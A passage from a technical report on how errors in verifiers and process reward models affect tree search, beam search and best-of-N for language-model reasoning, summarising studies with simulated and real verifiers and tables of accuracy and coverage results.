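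The proof counts false treasures. Suppose that the treasure is at the bottom of a tree of depth D. A wrong endpoint in another main branch can look better than the treasure if every pointer on the path between them is faulty and one of them points its way. About Δ^D endpoints lie that far away, and each path has about 2D pointers, so the expected number of better-looking endpoints is roughly

Δ^D × q^(2D) = (q²Δ)^D

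This has the same form as the growth of a dead end, with q²Δ in place of bα. Once q²Δ exceeds 1, the false treasures multiply with depth, and the searcher cannot tell from the pointers which endpoint is real.

A simpler searcher with no memory follows each pointer with a fixed probability and otherwise moves at random. It tolerates much less noise, working only if q is below a constant multiple of 1/Δ. If an adversary chooses where the faulty pointers lead, the limit for every algorithm is about 1/Δ.

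Language-model verifiers give scores instead of pointers, so these numerical thresholds don't apply to them directly. But the comparison suggests that a search should combine evidence from many states instead of trusting each verdict in turn. The search also needs to be able to backtrack, because many of the pointers in this model lead up the tree, and beam search can't follow those.

### A search lost in a dead end

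Feng, Gomes and Selman (2022), in *Left Heavy Tails and the Effectiveness of the Policy and Value Networks*, plotted the search graphs of typical runs of a best-first search on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The search used estimates of the best next move and the number of moves remaining, which came from neural networks trained on solved puzzles rather than from language models. At most states, the search went straight to the right move or explored a wrong branch of fewer than five states. At a few "critical nodes", the estimates were so wrong that the search explored a large region with no goal nearby.

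The value network, which estimated how many moves remained, was particularly weak at spotting dead ends. Feng and colleagues sampled 2,000 boards from each of three sets of puzzles and checked whether the network rated the correct next position above every dead-end alternative. It did for only 37% to 41% of the boards. The policy network, which estimated the best move, passed the same kind of test for 68% to 93%.

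They also counted dead regions of each size in 300 solved puzzles. The counts fell with size along a nearly straight line on log-log axes. If errors were independent and their rate was well below the turning point, large regions would be exponentially rare, but they were much more common than that. Even when the average error rate is low, therefore, a few mistakes can use up most of the search budget.

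On some hard puzzles nearly every run failed, but a few finished quickly. This would happen if a puzzle had, say, five critical nodes and the search chose correctly at each one half the time. Only one run in 32 would choose correctly at all five, but a series of short runs would reach a solution much sooner than one long run. In the experiments, splitting the same budget between several runs solved more puzzles once the budget was large enough. Each new run randomly switched off different parts of the networks, which changed their errors. Restarting would not help if the verifier always repeated the same mistake, unless the generator proposed different steps.

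### The same errors in different searches

| Search | False negative | False positive | Without an exact final check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam | Can lose the state for good | Takes another state's place, but total work stays fixed | Verifier must choose among finished solutions |
| Depth-first with pruning | Loses the state for good | Costs the whole accepted dead end | May stop at a wrong solution |
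| Best-first | Delays the state | Costs every state that outscores the waiting viable one | May stop at a wrong solution |
| Monte Carlo tree search | Delays the state, with few visits | Takes most of the visits while scores stay high | Verifier must choose among finished solutions |

The survival and growth formulas apply most directly to depth-first search. A stricter threshold lowers α but raises β, so it saves work in dead ends at a greater risk of losing the solution. Best-first search avoids that risk if its budget is unlimited, but the two kinds of error reinforce each other. When the verifier scores a viable state too low, the search reaches it only after extending everything with a better score. Here α is the chance that a dead end outscores that state, which rises as the state's score falls. If α exceeds 1/b, these dead ends multiply faster than the search can exhaust them.

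Monte Carlo tree search is guaranteed to keep visiting low-scoring states, but the visits can be very rare. In the earlier example, a dead end scores 0.7 and a viable state scores 0.2. If c = 1 and their descendants keep getting the same scores, the selection formula gives the viable state only about 20 of the first 1,000 visits and 33 of the first 10,000. If the solution lies behind a second choice of the same kind, only three or four of the first 1,000 visits choose the viable state both times. The search recovers much sooner if scores improve further along the viable route.

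Zawalski, Góral and colleagues (2024), in *What Matters in Hierarchical Search for Combinatorial Reasoning Problems?*, tested whether searches that can return to a postponed state withstand bad scores. They added random noise to a learned value function and left the model that proposed moves unchanged. Best-first search fell from solving nearly every problem to solving none in the worst case, and A* and Monte Carlo tree search behaved similarly. With limited search budgets, the ability to return to postponed states did not prevent these failures.

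In Sokoban, without added noise, 22.0% of the states that Monte Carlo tree search visited were dead ends, compared with 18.5% for best-first search and 13.7% for A*. Zawalski and colleagues attribute A*'s lower rate to its scoring, which counts the moves already made and so discourages the search from going too far down one bad path. They also explain that their value function can overlook dead ends because it learned from successful solutions, which contain none, so it was never trained to give dead ends low scores.

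An exact check of the final answer limits the harm from false positives. The search can discard a wrong solution and continue, so an overrated dead end wastes time but cannot become the answer. The check cannot recover a viable state that the search has already pruned. Without an exact check, the verifier must also choose among the finished solutions, some of which survived because it overrated their earlier steps. If a search produces at least one correct solution 72% of the time and the verifier then picks a wrong one in 19% of those cases, the overall success rate falls to about 58%.

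### When errors go together

The assumption that real verifiers violate most seriously is that their errors are independent. A model that wrongly classifies 481 as prime will probably accept every later step that relies on that mistake. In a study of backtracking search, Phua and colleagues tested how errors compound in a simple task, where a transformer had to confirm that it had visited all k branches of a node. Accuracy fell roughly as r^k, where r is the accuracy for one branch, as expected if errors are independent. At 128 branches it departed from this formula, which they attribute to correlated errors.

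Correlated errors can make the average result look better. Suppose the false-negative rate is 0 on half of all problems and 20% on the other half, averaging 10%. A single correct route then survives ten prunings 55% of the time, compared with 35% when every problem has the same rate. But all the failures occur on the hard half, where survival is 11%. Extra routes also help less, since three of them raise overall survival to 64%, compared with 72% under a uniform rate.

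The average false-positive rate can be a badly misleading guide to how many states a search explores in dead ends. With five continuations per state and a uniform false-positive rate of 10%, the search explores about 2 states per dead end on average. If the rate is instead 30% in a quarter of dead ends and about 3% in the rest, it still averages 10%, but the expected number of states explored by depth 10 rises to about 44 per dead end. Nearly all of these are in the quarter with the 30% rate.

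A wider beam also gives less protection when candidates share errors. In the example with 2 viable states and 14 dead ends, suppose that one misconception raises the scores of all 14 dead ends by two standard deviations. This erases the viable states' lead, so the verifier does no better than chance. The top state is a dead end 88% of the time, and a beam of four contains only dead ends 55% of the time, up from 1.5%. Joo and Klabjan acknowledge that their noise model leaves out shared errors, and their search method tries to counter them by keeping dissimilar candidates.

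Error rates also vary from state to state. In the Sudoku tests, emptier boards were harder to judge, and some PRMs caught fewer of the early errors in a solution. If β is highest at the start, a search is most likely to lose a state while many routes still depend on it.

The formulas are too pessimistic for written reasoning because they treat every dead end as permanent, while a generator can often notice a mistake and correct it. Suppose a search keeps one state and has a 10% chance at each step of moving from a sound state to a flawed one. After ten steps, its state is sound 35% of the time if flaws are permanent. If the generator also has a 30% chance at each step of repairing a flawed state, the figure rises to 75%.

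## Experiments with verifiers of controlled accuracy

Researchers can test such calculations by replacing the verifier with a program that has access to the right answer and makes mistakes at a rate they choose. Two groups did this in 2024, with models that are now far behind the best. One group concluded that whether search is worthwhile depends on the verifier, and the other concluded that the generator matters more.

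### Inverting the score at random

Ziru Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, used CodeLlama-13B, a code-writing model, as the generator for two tasks. In one, it turned questions about a database into SQL, the standard query language (400 questions from a collection called Spider and 300 from a harder one called Bird). In the other, it wrote Python programs to solve 500 word problems from GSM8K. They compared three ways of using a verifier:

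- Re-ranking is best-of-N with five complete programs.
- Iterative correction takes the best of five programs, has the generator revise it, and repeats this for up to ten rounds.
- Tree search extends the highest-scoring partial program by one SQL clause or one line of Python. It completes each candidate with rollouts and gives it the best score that any of them receives.

The verifier therefore scored only complete programs, even in the tree search. In a preliminary study, language models struggled to score partial ones.

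The simulated verifier computed a true score s between 0 and 1. For GSM8K, s was 1 if the program's answer was right and 0 otherwise. For SQL, s measured how closely the first rows of the program's output matched the first rows of the correct query's output. The verifier then returned s with probability τ and 1 − s otherwise.

Re-ranking improved linearly as τ rose. On the SQL tasks, all three methods needed a τ of about 0.8 to beat a single program generated without a verifier. Tree search did worse than the other two at every setting up to 0.8, then improved sharply and overtook them at 0.9. The claim that tree search needs a verifier with at least 90% accuracy comes from this result. The crossing point could be anywhere between 0.8 and 0.9, and the result applies to one generator and one search design.

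That design probably accounts for part of the jump. Suppose a candidate is a dead end and all five of its rollouts are wrong. The search keeps the best of the five scores, so the candidate gets a perfect score if the verifier inverts even one of them. On GSM8K, the chance of this is 1 − τ⁵, which is 67% at τ = 0.8 and 41% at τ = 0.9.

Tree search also took 10 to 20 times as long as the other methods, mainly because of the rollouts.

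### Real verifiers in the same system

Ziru Chen and colleagues then measured how often real models gave a correct program a higher score than a wrong one. GPT-4-Turbo did so for 76.5% of pairs on Spider, 76.2% on Bird and 93.8% on GSM8K. It was the only model to pass 90% on any task without help, but they left it out of the full-system tests because of its cost and used GPT-3.5-Turbo and versions of CodeLlama instead.

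These weaker verifiers improved a great deal when they could run the programs. In half of 50 sampled mistakes by CodeLlama-13B on Bird, the model had preferred a query that would not run. The improved verifiers gave such programs a score of zero and were given the output of the others. The table shows GPT-3.5-Turbo with and without program execution, and the simulated verifier at τ = 1. The last three columns give the percentage of problems solved.

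| Task | Verifier | Pairs ranked correctly | Re-ranking | Iterative correction | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | GPT-3.5 | 67.0% | 58.3 | 52.7 | 56.2 |
| Spider | GPT-3.5, running programs | 90.0% | 67.0 | 67.5 | 66.0 |
| Spider | Simulated, no errors | – | 71.0 | 76.0 | 76.2 |
| Bird | GPT-3.5 | 64.3% | 18.0 | 17.3 | 14.0 |
| Bird | GPT-3.5, running programs | 89.2% | 22.3 | 25.0 | 22.7 |
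| Bird | Simulated, no errors | – | 27.0 | 32.7 | 29.3 |
| GSM8K | GPT-3.5 | 72.1% | 47.0 | 37.0 | 50.0 |
| GSM8K | GPT-3.5, running programs | 76.5% | 47.6 | 48.4 | 51.0 |
| GSM8K | Simulated, no errors | – | 64.1 | 66.0 | 73.0 |

Without a verifier, the generator solved 62.3% of the Spider problems, so searching with plain GPT-3.5 was worse than not searching. The GSM8K figures for tree search come from only 100 problems, and none of the differences between methods on that task is statistically significant.

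GPT-3.5 verified programs with about 90% accuracy on both SQL tasks when it could run them. Based on the simulation, tree search should have outperformed re-ranking at that accuracy, but the two performed almost equally well. One likely reason is that accuracy was measured on programs generated for re-ranking, not on the candidates that tree search selects.

An analysis of failures supports this. With the strongest verifier tested in the full system for each task, re-ranking solved 61 problems that tree search did not. In 35 of them, the verifier had scored a wrong program above a correct one. In the other 26, the search ended before it found a correct program. When a wrong partial program scored highly, the search explored little else.

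Even the error-free verifier sometimes gave tree search too little guidance. On Bird, iterative correction solved 25 problems that tree search missed. In 12 of these, tree search had to choose between partial programs with equal scores and chose badly. Such ties could occur early in the search because the verifier checked only finished programs, so every candidate scored zero until a rollout produced a correct program.

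### Simulating the generator as well

Qiqi Chen and colleagues, whose study of Tree of Thoughts supplied the earlier Game of 24 definitions, simulated the generator and the verifier in separate experiments. Their simulated generator made each proposed step viable with probability p. For each place in the beam, their simulated verifier chose a viable step with probability p, if one was available. They used the Game of 24 and Knights and Knaves, a logic puzzle in which each character either always tells the truth or always lies. In their version, the solver has to work out which type each of three characters is, one at a time.

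Qiqi Chen and colleagues paired real generators with simulated verifiers of 20% to 100% accuracy. Success rose with the verifier's accuracy for every generator on both puzzles, and the strongest generator gained the most in the Game of 24. In Knights and Knaves, search beat ordinary written reasoning only when the verifier was highly accurate. They attribute this to the puzzle's small number of choices, which makes it easier to solve without search. Compounding errors could also contribute, because this search keeps only one state at each of three steps. With a perfect generator, a verifier of 80% accuracy would choose correctly at all three steps 51% of the time (0.8³), and one of 60% accuracy only 22%. By comparison, Llama-3.1-70B solved about 40% of the puzzles by written reasoning alone.

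Real verifiers of 8, 27 and 70 billion parameters performed almost identically in the Game of 24 when paired with simulated generators. The next table shows the results in that game when both the generator and the verifier were real models. The figures are average success rates, which give no credit for extra attempts at the same puzzle.

| Generator | Written reasoning, no search | 2B verifier | 8B verifier | 70B verifier |
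|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1.6% | 0.2% | 1.3% | 1.9% |
| Llama-3-70B | 10.4% | 10.8% | 33.4% | 33.8% |

With the 70B verifier, replacing the small generator with the large one raised success 18-fold. With the large generator, moving from the 8B to the 70B verifier added only 0.4 percentage points. But moving from the 2B to the 8B verifier tripled the success rate, so a bad enough verifier did hold the search back. (The 2B model is from Google's Gemma family and the others are Llama models, so size may not be the only cause.)

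A better verifier could not have made up for the small generator's weaknesses. In tests of a closely related 8B model, fewer than a quarter of the candidates were viable in the first two steps. Small models also often failed at the end, where they copied the examples in the prompt instead of combining three equations into one expression.

### How far the two studies disagree

Ziru Chen and colleagues varied the verifier's accuracy, while Qiqi Chen and colleagues based their conclusion on a comparison of verifiers of different sizes. The larger Llama models were not much better than the 8B one at judging Game of 24 states, so this comparison does not show that judging is unimportant. Accuracy did matter in the same study's experiments with simulated verifiers.

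The generator and verifier also limit each other. Suppose a search keeps one state at each of three steps, the generator offers a viable step with probability g, and the verifier then picks a viable one with probability v. The chance of success is (gv)³. With g = 0.3, raising v from 0.6 to 0.9 increases the chance of success from 0.6% to 2%. With g = 0.9, the same improvement increases it from 16% to 53%. Verifier accuracy will therefore appear to matter little in a study with a weak generator, as will generator quality in a study with a weak verifier.

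*On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) gives a similar example from code, where the task was writing test cases. It replaced a trained verifier with an exact, rule-based one, and the trained verifier came close to the exact one's accuracy. Larger settings for its backtracking method did not reliably help either, and the paper conjectures that the generator was the bottleneck.

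Some disagreement remains over when search is worth using. Qiqi Chen and colleagues found that search with an 8B verifier solved three times as many Game of 24 puzzles as written reasoning, although the verifier was probably far from perfect. But they did not test re-ranking, which uses the same verifier on several complete solutions and is harder to beat than written reasoning. Their results therefore neither confirm nor refute the 90% threshold.

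Their advice to pair a large generator with a small verifier is also dated, because it assumes that stronger models judge states no better than weaker ones. That assumption no longer holds with reasoning models. In the puzzle tests described earlier, o1 rejected far fewer viable Game of 24 states than GPT-4o did.

### Injecting one kind of error at a time

A single accuracy setting mixes false positives with false negatives. Phua and colleagues separated them in their logic-puzzle experiments by starting with an exact detector of dead ends and corrupting its verdicts in one direction only. (They call a rejected viable state a false positive, while this report calls it a false negative.) The table shows the share of puzzles solved.

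| Error rate | Only false negatives | Only false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 96% | 100% |
| 10% | 89% | 100% |
| 20% | 56% | 100% |
| 30% | 17% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 100% |

False negatives lowered the solve rate less than the formula for a single route predicts. With about 20 branch points on the way to a solution, a 10% false negative rate would leave a given route intact only 12% of the time. The search still solved 89% of the puzzles because most had several routes to a solution.

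False positives did no harm in this range because the search could backtrack when it hit a contradiction. The errors were also random, so the detector could still catch a dead end one level below where it first missed it. Each variable in these puzzles has two possible values, so undetected dead ends multiply with depth only when the false positive rate exceeds 50%, the highest rate tested. Above that rate, false positives must start to do harm, because a search with no detector solved only 51% of the puzzles.

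The two errors change places when a system chooses among finished solutions without an exact check. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, analyses a version of best-of-N that picks at random among the solutions its verifier accepts. Let p be the chance that a sample is correct, FNR and FPR the two error rates, a = p × (1 − FNR) the chance that a sample is both correct and accepted, and s = a + (1 − p) × FPR the chance that it is accepted at all. With N samples,

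chance of returning a correct solution = (a ÷ s) × [1 − (1 − s)^N]

The second factor approaches 1 as N grows, so success cannot exceed a ÷ s, the verifier's precision. With p = 5% and both error rates at 10%, this limit is 32%, as in the earlier precision example. The table shows the two types of error separately.

| Verifier, with p = 5% | Success with 20 samples | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 64% | 100% |
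| 10% false negatives only | 60% | 100% |
| 10% false positives only | 33% | 34% |

Here a false positive can become the final answer, while a false negative only wastes a sample. Phua and colleagues' puzzles had an exact test for finished solutions, so a false positive could never become the final answer. Which error should worry a developer more therefore depends on whether the system can check its final answer exactly and whether it can return to rejected states.

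Iyengar also applied a simulated verifier to real solutions whose correctness was known. Coverage kept rising with more samples, but success levelled off at the predicted ceiling. *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) uses a similar design for code, with artificial verifiers that reject about 25%, 50% or 75% of incorrect programs. Both studies simulate verifiers that judge complete solutions, while Phua and colleagues simulate one that judges partial solutions, but with a six-million-parameter transformer on formal puzzles, not a language model writing prose.

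### What random errors leave out

Randomly inverted verdicts do not reproduce the mistakes that a verifier repeats or shares with other verifiers. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers in one set of MATH solutions were accepted as correct by at least six of eight language-model judges.

Real error rates also vary with the position in the search. Phua and colleagues trained their own dead-end detector, mostly on easy, shallow dead ends. During search it had to detect hard ones near the critical decisions, and more than ten times as much training data did not make it precise enough. They also simulated errors that depended on depth or came in clusters, and the search remained about as sensitive to false negatives. This suggests that clustering makes little difference, but the simulated errors still did not reproduce the systematic errors of a real verifier.

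Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, warn that all the lines of reasoning in a beam may converge on the same group of states that the verifier overrates. Random inversions don't create such a group, because they spread false positives evenly over the dead ends.

The closest evidence on how much the pattern of errors matters comes from experiments on training, which, like search, favours whatever the verifier rewards. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) injected errors into the unit tests used to train coding models. Some errors were independent, while others corrupted a whole group of results at once. However, the paper drew new errors each time a problem came up, and notes that this does not model persistent blind spots.

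*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) used persistent errors. Its verifier accepted wrong numerical answers within a certain distance of the right one. One variant accepted errors in only one direction, either too high or too low, which halved the accepted range. This variant had a lower false-positive rate at the start of training but produced worse models, apparently because it consistently pushed them towards overestimates or underestimates.

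## Search with real verifiers compared with plain sampling

Full search runs use a real verifier instead of a simulated one and compare the result with the simplest alternative, spending the compute budget on independent solutions. Search does better in some studies and sampling does better in others, partly because the studies define success and measure compute differently.

### Coverage, accuracy and cost

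Unlike coverage, accuracy counts only the one answer the system returns. Sampling tends to do well on coverage because independent solutions differ. Solutions from a beam search often share their early steps, so they are more likely to be right or wrong together. Coverage and accuracy are equal when an exact check can pick out the correct solution, as in formal proof.

The simplest way to measure compute is to count finished solutions, but this omits the candidates that a search writes and then discards. A beam search that keeps four states and writes eight continuations of each produces about as much text as 32 independent solutions, though it finishes only four.

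Counting tokens avoids this problem. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, distinguish total tokens, which measure computation, from sequential tokens, which the model must write one after another and which set the minimum waiting time. A hundred independent solutions of 1,000 tokens each take 100,000 total tokens but only 1,000 sequential ones. (They also found that wider beams did not help and often hurt, but their beam search ranked states by the generator's own probabilities, so it did not test a step verifier.)

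Token counts usually leave out the verifier's work. Wei and colleagues recommend reporting it separately, and approximate the total computation as

2 × P_gen × T_gen + 2 × P_ver × T_ver + C_check

where P is the number of parameters in the generator or verifier, T the number of tokens it processes, and C_check the cost of any exact check, such as running tests. By this formula, a 72-billion-parameter PRM that reads everything a 7-billion-parameter generator writes uses about ten times as much computation as the generator.

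### Beam search and best-of-N on MATH in 2024

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* compared the methods on 500 MATH problems, with Google's PaLM 2-S* as the generator. Budgets ranged from 4 to 256 generations. A beam search with a budget of N generated N candidates per step, so it produced about as much text as N complete solutions. The final answer was the one with the most votes, weighted by the PRM's scores.

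Beam search was clearly more accurate than best-of-N at small compute budgets. Its lead shrank as the budget grew, and at large budgets it often fell behind. Lookahead search was generally the least accurate of the three at the same budget, although looking ahead should make the verifier's scores more accurate.

The researchers attributed the decline to over-optimisation, in which a search selects so strongly for high scores that it finds states the verifier overrates instead of good ones. Some of the top-scoring solutions ended in repetitive steps that added almost nothing, and others were only one or two steps long. The cause is the same as in the earlier calculations, where the highest of many noisy scores tends to be an overestimate. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) traces this effect to 1993 work on reinforcement learning.

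The researchers also sorted the problems into five groups by how often the generator solved them unaided. In the two easiest groups, beam search got worse as its budget grew, while best-of-N did not. Beam search consistently beat best-of-N in the next two groups, and neither method made much progress on the hardest. They argue that the verifier is mostly right about easy problems, so more search mainly amplifies its quirks. On harder problems, the generator seldom finds the answer alone, so the verifier's guidance helps more.

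Choosing the best method for each level of difficulty nearly matched best-of-N while using 16 generations instead of 64. But this comparison excludes the 2,048 samples per problem used to estimate difficulty, which is eight times the largest search budget. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* later found that the best method also depends on which generator and PRM a system uses.

### Search falls behind on coverage

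Yu and colleagues compared the coverage of beam search and repeated sampling. They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter generators, Mistral and DeepSeekMath, on the training problems. For each generator, they trained a value model on final-answer correctness alone and a PRM on the rollout labels from Math-Shepherd. Beam search generated eight candidates for each state it kept.

On GSM8K, with one finished solution per problem, PRM-guided search beat repeated sampling by more than 20 percentage points. By 16 solutions, it had fallen behind, and at 32 it trailed by about 5 points. On MATH, repeated sampling overtook search guided by the value model at four solutions. At 32, search trailed by about 20 points with the value model and nearly 30 with the PRM.

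The next table shows the difference in coverage for DeepSeekMath by MATH difficulty level, in percentage points. A positive number means search did better. For the last two rows, Yu and colleagues excluded the tested level from the training data, so the problems were less familiar to both the generator and the verifier.

| Problems | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions | PRM, 1 solution | PRM, 32 solutions |
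|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, left out of training | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| Level 5, left out of training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

With 32 solutions, search fell furthest behind plain sampling on hard and unfamiliar problems, where people most want it to help. The PRM did worse than the value model in almost every comparison. Yu and colleagues suspect this was because of its training data, which they found to be noisy and missing some step labels.

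These results measure coverage, whereas the 2024 finding that beam search helps on harder problems concerns accuracy, so the two do not necessarily conflict. Coverage requires only one correct solution among 32, and independent sampling has a fair chance of producing one on a hard problem. Accuracy also requires the system to choose that solution, so a search can improve accuracy by producing correct solutions more often on some problems, even if it finds none on others. With only one finished solution, coverage and accuracy are the same, and in that case Yu and colleagues also found the largest gains on problems of medium difficulty.

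Comparing the methods at equal numbers of finished solutions favours search in this experiment. The search writes eight candidates for each state it keeps, so 32 finished solutions from search take about as much text as 256 independent ones. Even search's lead at one solution depends on this way of comparing, because repeated sampling could have written eight solutions with the same amount of text. On MATH, four independent solutions gave at least as much coverage as four from search guided by the value model, so eight independent solutions would almost certainly have given more coverage than one from search. The system would then need some way to choose among the eight.

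In a second test, Yu and colleagues kept eight states throughout and increased the number of candidates. Coverage did not improve and sometimes fell. The earlier calculation showed that more candidates should help if the verifier's errors are independent and normally distributed, so this result suggests that these verifiers systematically overrate some dead ends.

### Tracing the failures

A search can fail because the generator never writes a viable candidate or because the verifier discards every viable one. Yu and colleagues examined failed searches in which the value model kept 8 of 64 candidates at each step. They counted a candidate as viable if any of its rollouts (4 on GSM8K, 16 on MATH) reached the right answer. Discarding every viable candidate accounted for 84% to 89% of the failures on GSM8K, 77% to 80% on MATH, and 81% to 84% in the tests with a level left out.

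With so few rollouts, every rollout from a viable candidate can fail. If that candidate was the only viable one, the failure is counted as the generator's, even though the verifier may have discarded the candidate. Such errors make the estimated share of selection failures too low.

Lucky rollouts have the opposite effect. Suppose that all 64 candidates at a step are equally bad, and that each rollout has a 0.1% chance of reaching the right answer. With 16 rollouts per candidate, there is a 52% chance that at least one of the 56 discarded candidates succeeds while none of the 8 kept ones does. This would be counted as a selection failure, although no verifier could have chosen better. With 4 rollouts per candidate, the chance is 19%. The true share of selection failures could therefore be higher or lower than reported.

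A separate test supports the conclusion that selection is a serious weakness. Yu and colleagues generated up to 256 candidates for the first step alone. As the number grew, more problems had at least one viable candidate, but the rate at which the verifier kept a viable one rose only slightly, stayed flat or fell. Keeping 16 candidates instead of fewer narrowed this gap but did not close it. During full searches, selection failures were concentrated at steps where few candidates were viable.

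### Two simple repairs

Yu and colleagues tried two ways of relying less on the verifier. In the first, the search draws states at random, with probabilities proportional to

exp(score ÷ temperature)

so that low-scoring states have some chance of surviving. A higher temperature makes the choice more even. In the second, the generator completes each candidate once, the value model scores the completed solution, and the search uses that score alone or averages it with the original one.

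The table shows how many percentage points each change added to selection accuracy, which is the share of selections that kept at least one viable candidate when one was available.

| Change | GSM8K | MATH | Level 4, left out | Level 5, left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice, temperature 0.1 | +1.6 | +2.8 | +8.7 | +5.3 |
| Random choice, temperature 1 | +2.0 | +5.4 | +11.8 | +10.3 |
| Random choice, temperature 10 | +1.6 | +6.1 | +11.2 | +11.2 |
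| One rollout, averaged with the original score | +1.3 | −0.8 | +2.1 | +1.8 |
| One rollout, used alone | +1.8 | +1.7 | +6.0 | +2.5 |

The value model was trained on labels of 0 and 1, so its scores should lie roughly in that range. At a temperature of 10, a candidate with a score of 1 is then only about 11% more likely to be drawn than one with a score of 0. This means that choosing almost at random kept a viable candidate more often than trusting the verifier did.

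Random choice can score well on this measure without solving more problems. If 8 of the 64 candidates are viable, drawing 8 at random keeps at least one of them 68% of the time. But on average, about one in eight of the surviving states would be viable, the same share as before the selection, so the search would gain little over plain sampling. Yu and colleagues measured selection accuracy at steps from their original searches and did not report how many problems the repaired searches solved.

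The rollouts helped less and took much more compute. In a ten-step solution, the search generates about five and a half times as much text if it completes every candidate. It also still depends on the verifier, because the same value model scores the completed solutions.

### One generator and verifier on 23 problem sets

Cinquin and colleagues paired a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math generator with the Qwen PRM of the same size and ran them on 23 sets of mathematics problems, from primary-school arithmetic to AIME. The table gives the average accuracy of the returned answers across the sets and the number of generated tokens relative to eight independent solutions.

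| Method | Accuracy | Text generated |
|---|---|---|
| Eight solutions, perfect choice | 79.8% | 1 |
| Best-of-8 | 72.7% | 1 |
| Majority vote of eight | 71.4% | 1 |
| Beam search keeping one state, six candidates | 71.6% | 0.7 |
| Beam search keeping four states, six candidates each | 71.9% | 2.6 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% | 10.9 |
| Best-first search | 46.0% | 8.0 |

Neither the four-state beam search nor Monte Carlo tree search differed significantly in accuracy from best-of-8, so the study doesn't show that either is less accurate. Both generated more text than best-of-8 without a measurable gain. The one-state search scored about one point lower than best-of-8 but generated a third less text, so best-of-5 would be a fairer comparison.

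An oddly low score on MMLU-STEM, a multiple-choice set, reduces the average for Monte Carlo tree search. It scored 31.7% on that set, while best-of-8 scored 74.0%. Without MMLU-STEM, tree search would average 73.0%, slightly above the 72.6% for best-of-8. It also solved three more of the 30 problems than best-of-8 did in each of the two AIME sets. These gains are small given that tree search generated eleven times as much text, but it was not generally worse at finding answers.

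Best-first search did badly mainly because it often failed to finish. It reached a complete solution in only 53% of cases, compared with 98% for best-of-8, probably because it kept going back to postponed states until its budget ran out.

On average across the sets, at least one of the eight independent solutions was correct for 79.8% of the problems, so best-of-8 scored about seven points lower than it would have if the PRM had always picked a correct solution when there was one. Tree search relies on the PRM more, because it also uses the scores of unfinished solutions. Those scores predict the final answer less well at earlier steps, and they were less reliable on problem sets other than GSM8K and MATH, which supplied the PRM's training problems. Monte Carlo tree search had the best average rank among the tree searches, and in this set-up it used the PRM only on finished solutions.

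Generating more candidates didn't improve accuracy either. Raising the number from 6 to 20 in the one-state search more than tripled the amount of text generated, while accuracy went from 71.6% to 71.2%. Cinquin and colleagues also designed a method that stopped sampling when another candidate seemed unlikely to raise the best score enough to justify generating it. Its accuracy was 71.4% at most. They tested only one generator and one PRM, but they expect similar results from other PRMs with the same weaknesses.

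### Results in favour of guided search

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 found that guided search beat sampling when both used similar amounts of compute. In *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used small DeepSeek reasoning models, which write solutions of 10,000 tokens or more. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter value model on 2.5 million solutions and used it to guide a beam search on 120 problems from four recent competitions. At each step, the search extended every surviving solution with two alternative blocks of 4,096 tokens, then kept half of the results.

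With a budget of 256 generations, the 1.5-billion-parameter generator reached an accuracy of 45.7% using search. A majority vote among 256 independent solutions reached 39.7%, and the same vote weighted by the value model's scores reached 43.2%. So of the 6-point gain, 3.5 points came from weighting the votes and 2.5, or about three problems, from the search itself. Solutions found by search were also 12% shorter on average, partly because the plain generator often ran until it hit the length limit.

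Wang and colleagues estimate that the value model uses well under 1% as much computation as generation. The formula from Wei and colleagues suggests far more, because a value model that is as large as the generator and reads every token needs about as much computation as the generator used to write them. Reading is still faster than writing, since a model can process many tokens at once. The value model's computation matters for the comparison with the plain vote, but much less for the comparison with the weighted vote, which uses the same value model.

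Yang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Thought-Level Beam Search for Reasoning*, compared the methods on equal hardware. Their system, Gambit, keeps a fixed number of solutions running at once. At regular intervals it drops the lowest-scoring ones and starts new branches from the highest-scoring ones. A small network scores the solutions from the generator's internal activations, so the system doesn't need a second language model to process the text.

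Gambit used up to 68.5% fewer tokens than parallel sampling. Compared with methods that prune solutions without replacing them, it was 6.7 percentage points more accurate on the 2024 Harvard-MIT tournament and 3.3 points on AIME 2025. On sets of 30 problems, those gains amount to two more problems solved on the Harvard-MIT tournament and one more on AIME.

The gain on a single problem can be much larger. On one hard AIME problem, 6.2% of independent attempts were correct. When Yang and colleagues paused 64 attempts midway and sampled 64 continuations of the highest-scoring one, 87.5% of the continuations were correct. On another problem, the share correct rose from 1.6% to 39.1%. They chose these problems as illustrations, and they warn that committing to a single state can also produce many confident wrong answers.

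Gan and colleagues compared seven verifiers, changing nothing else. Their generator, Qwen3-1.7B, solved 65.8% of 500 MATH problems in a single attempt. The table shows its accuracy with five of the verifiers, both in best-of-N and in a beam search that kept four states and generated twelve candidates for each.

| Verifier | Beam search | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|
| PRM trained on human step labels only | 61.4% | 76.0% |
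| Value model trained on final answers only | 74.9% | 77.9% |
| PRM trained on both kinds of label | 75.6% | 78.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 75.8% | 79.9% |
| New PRM by Gan and colleagues | 79.8% | 78.3% |

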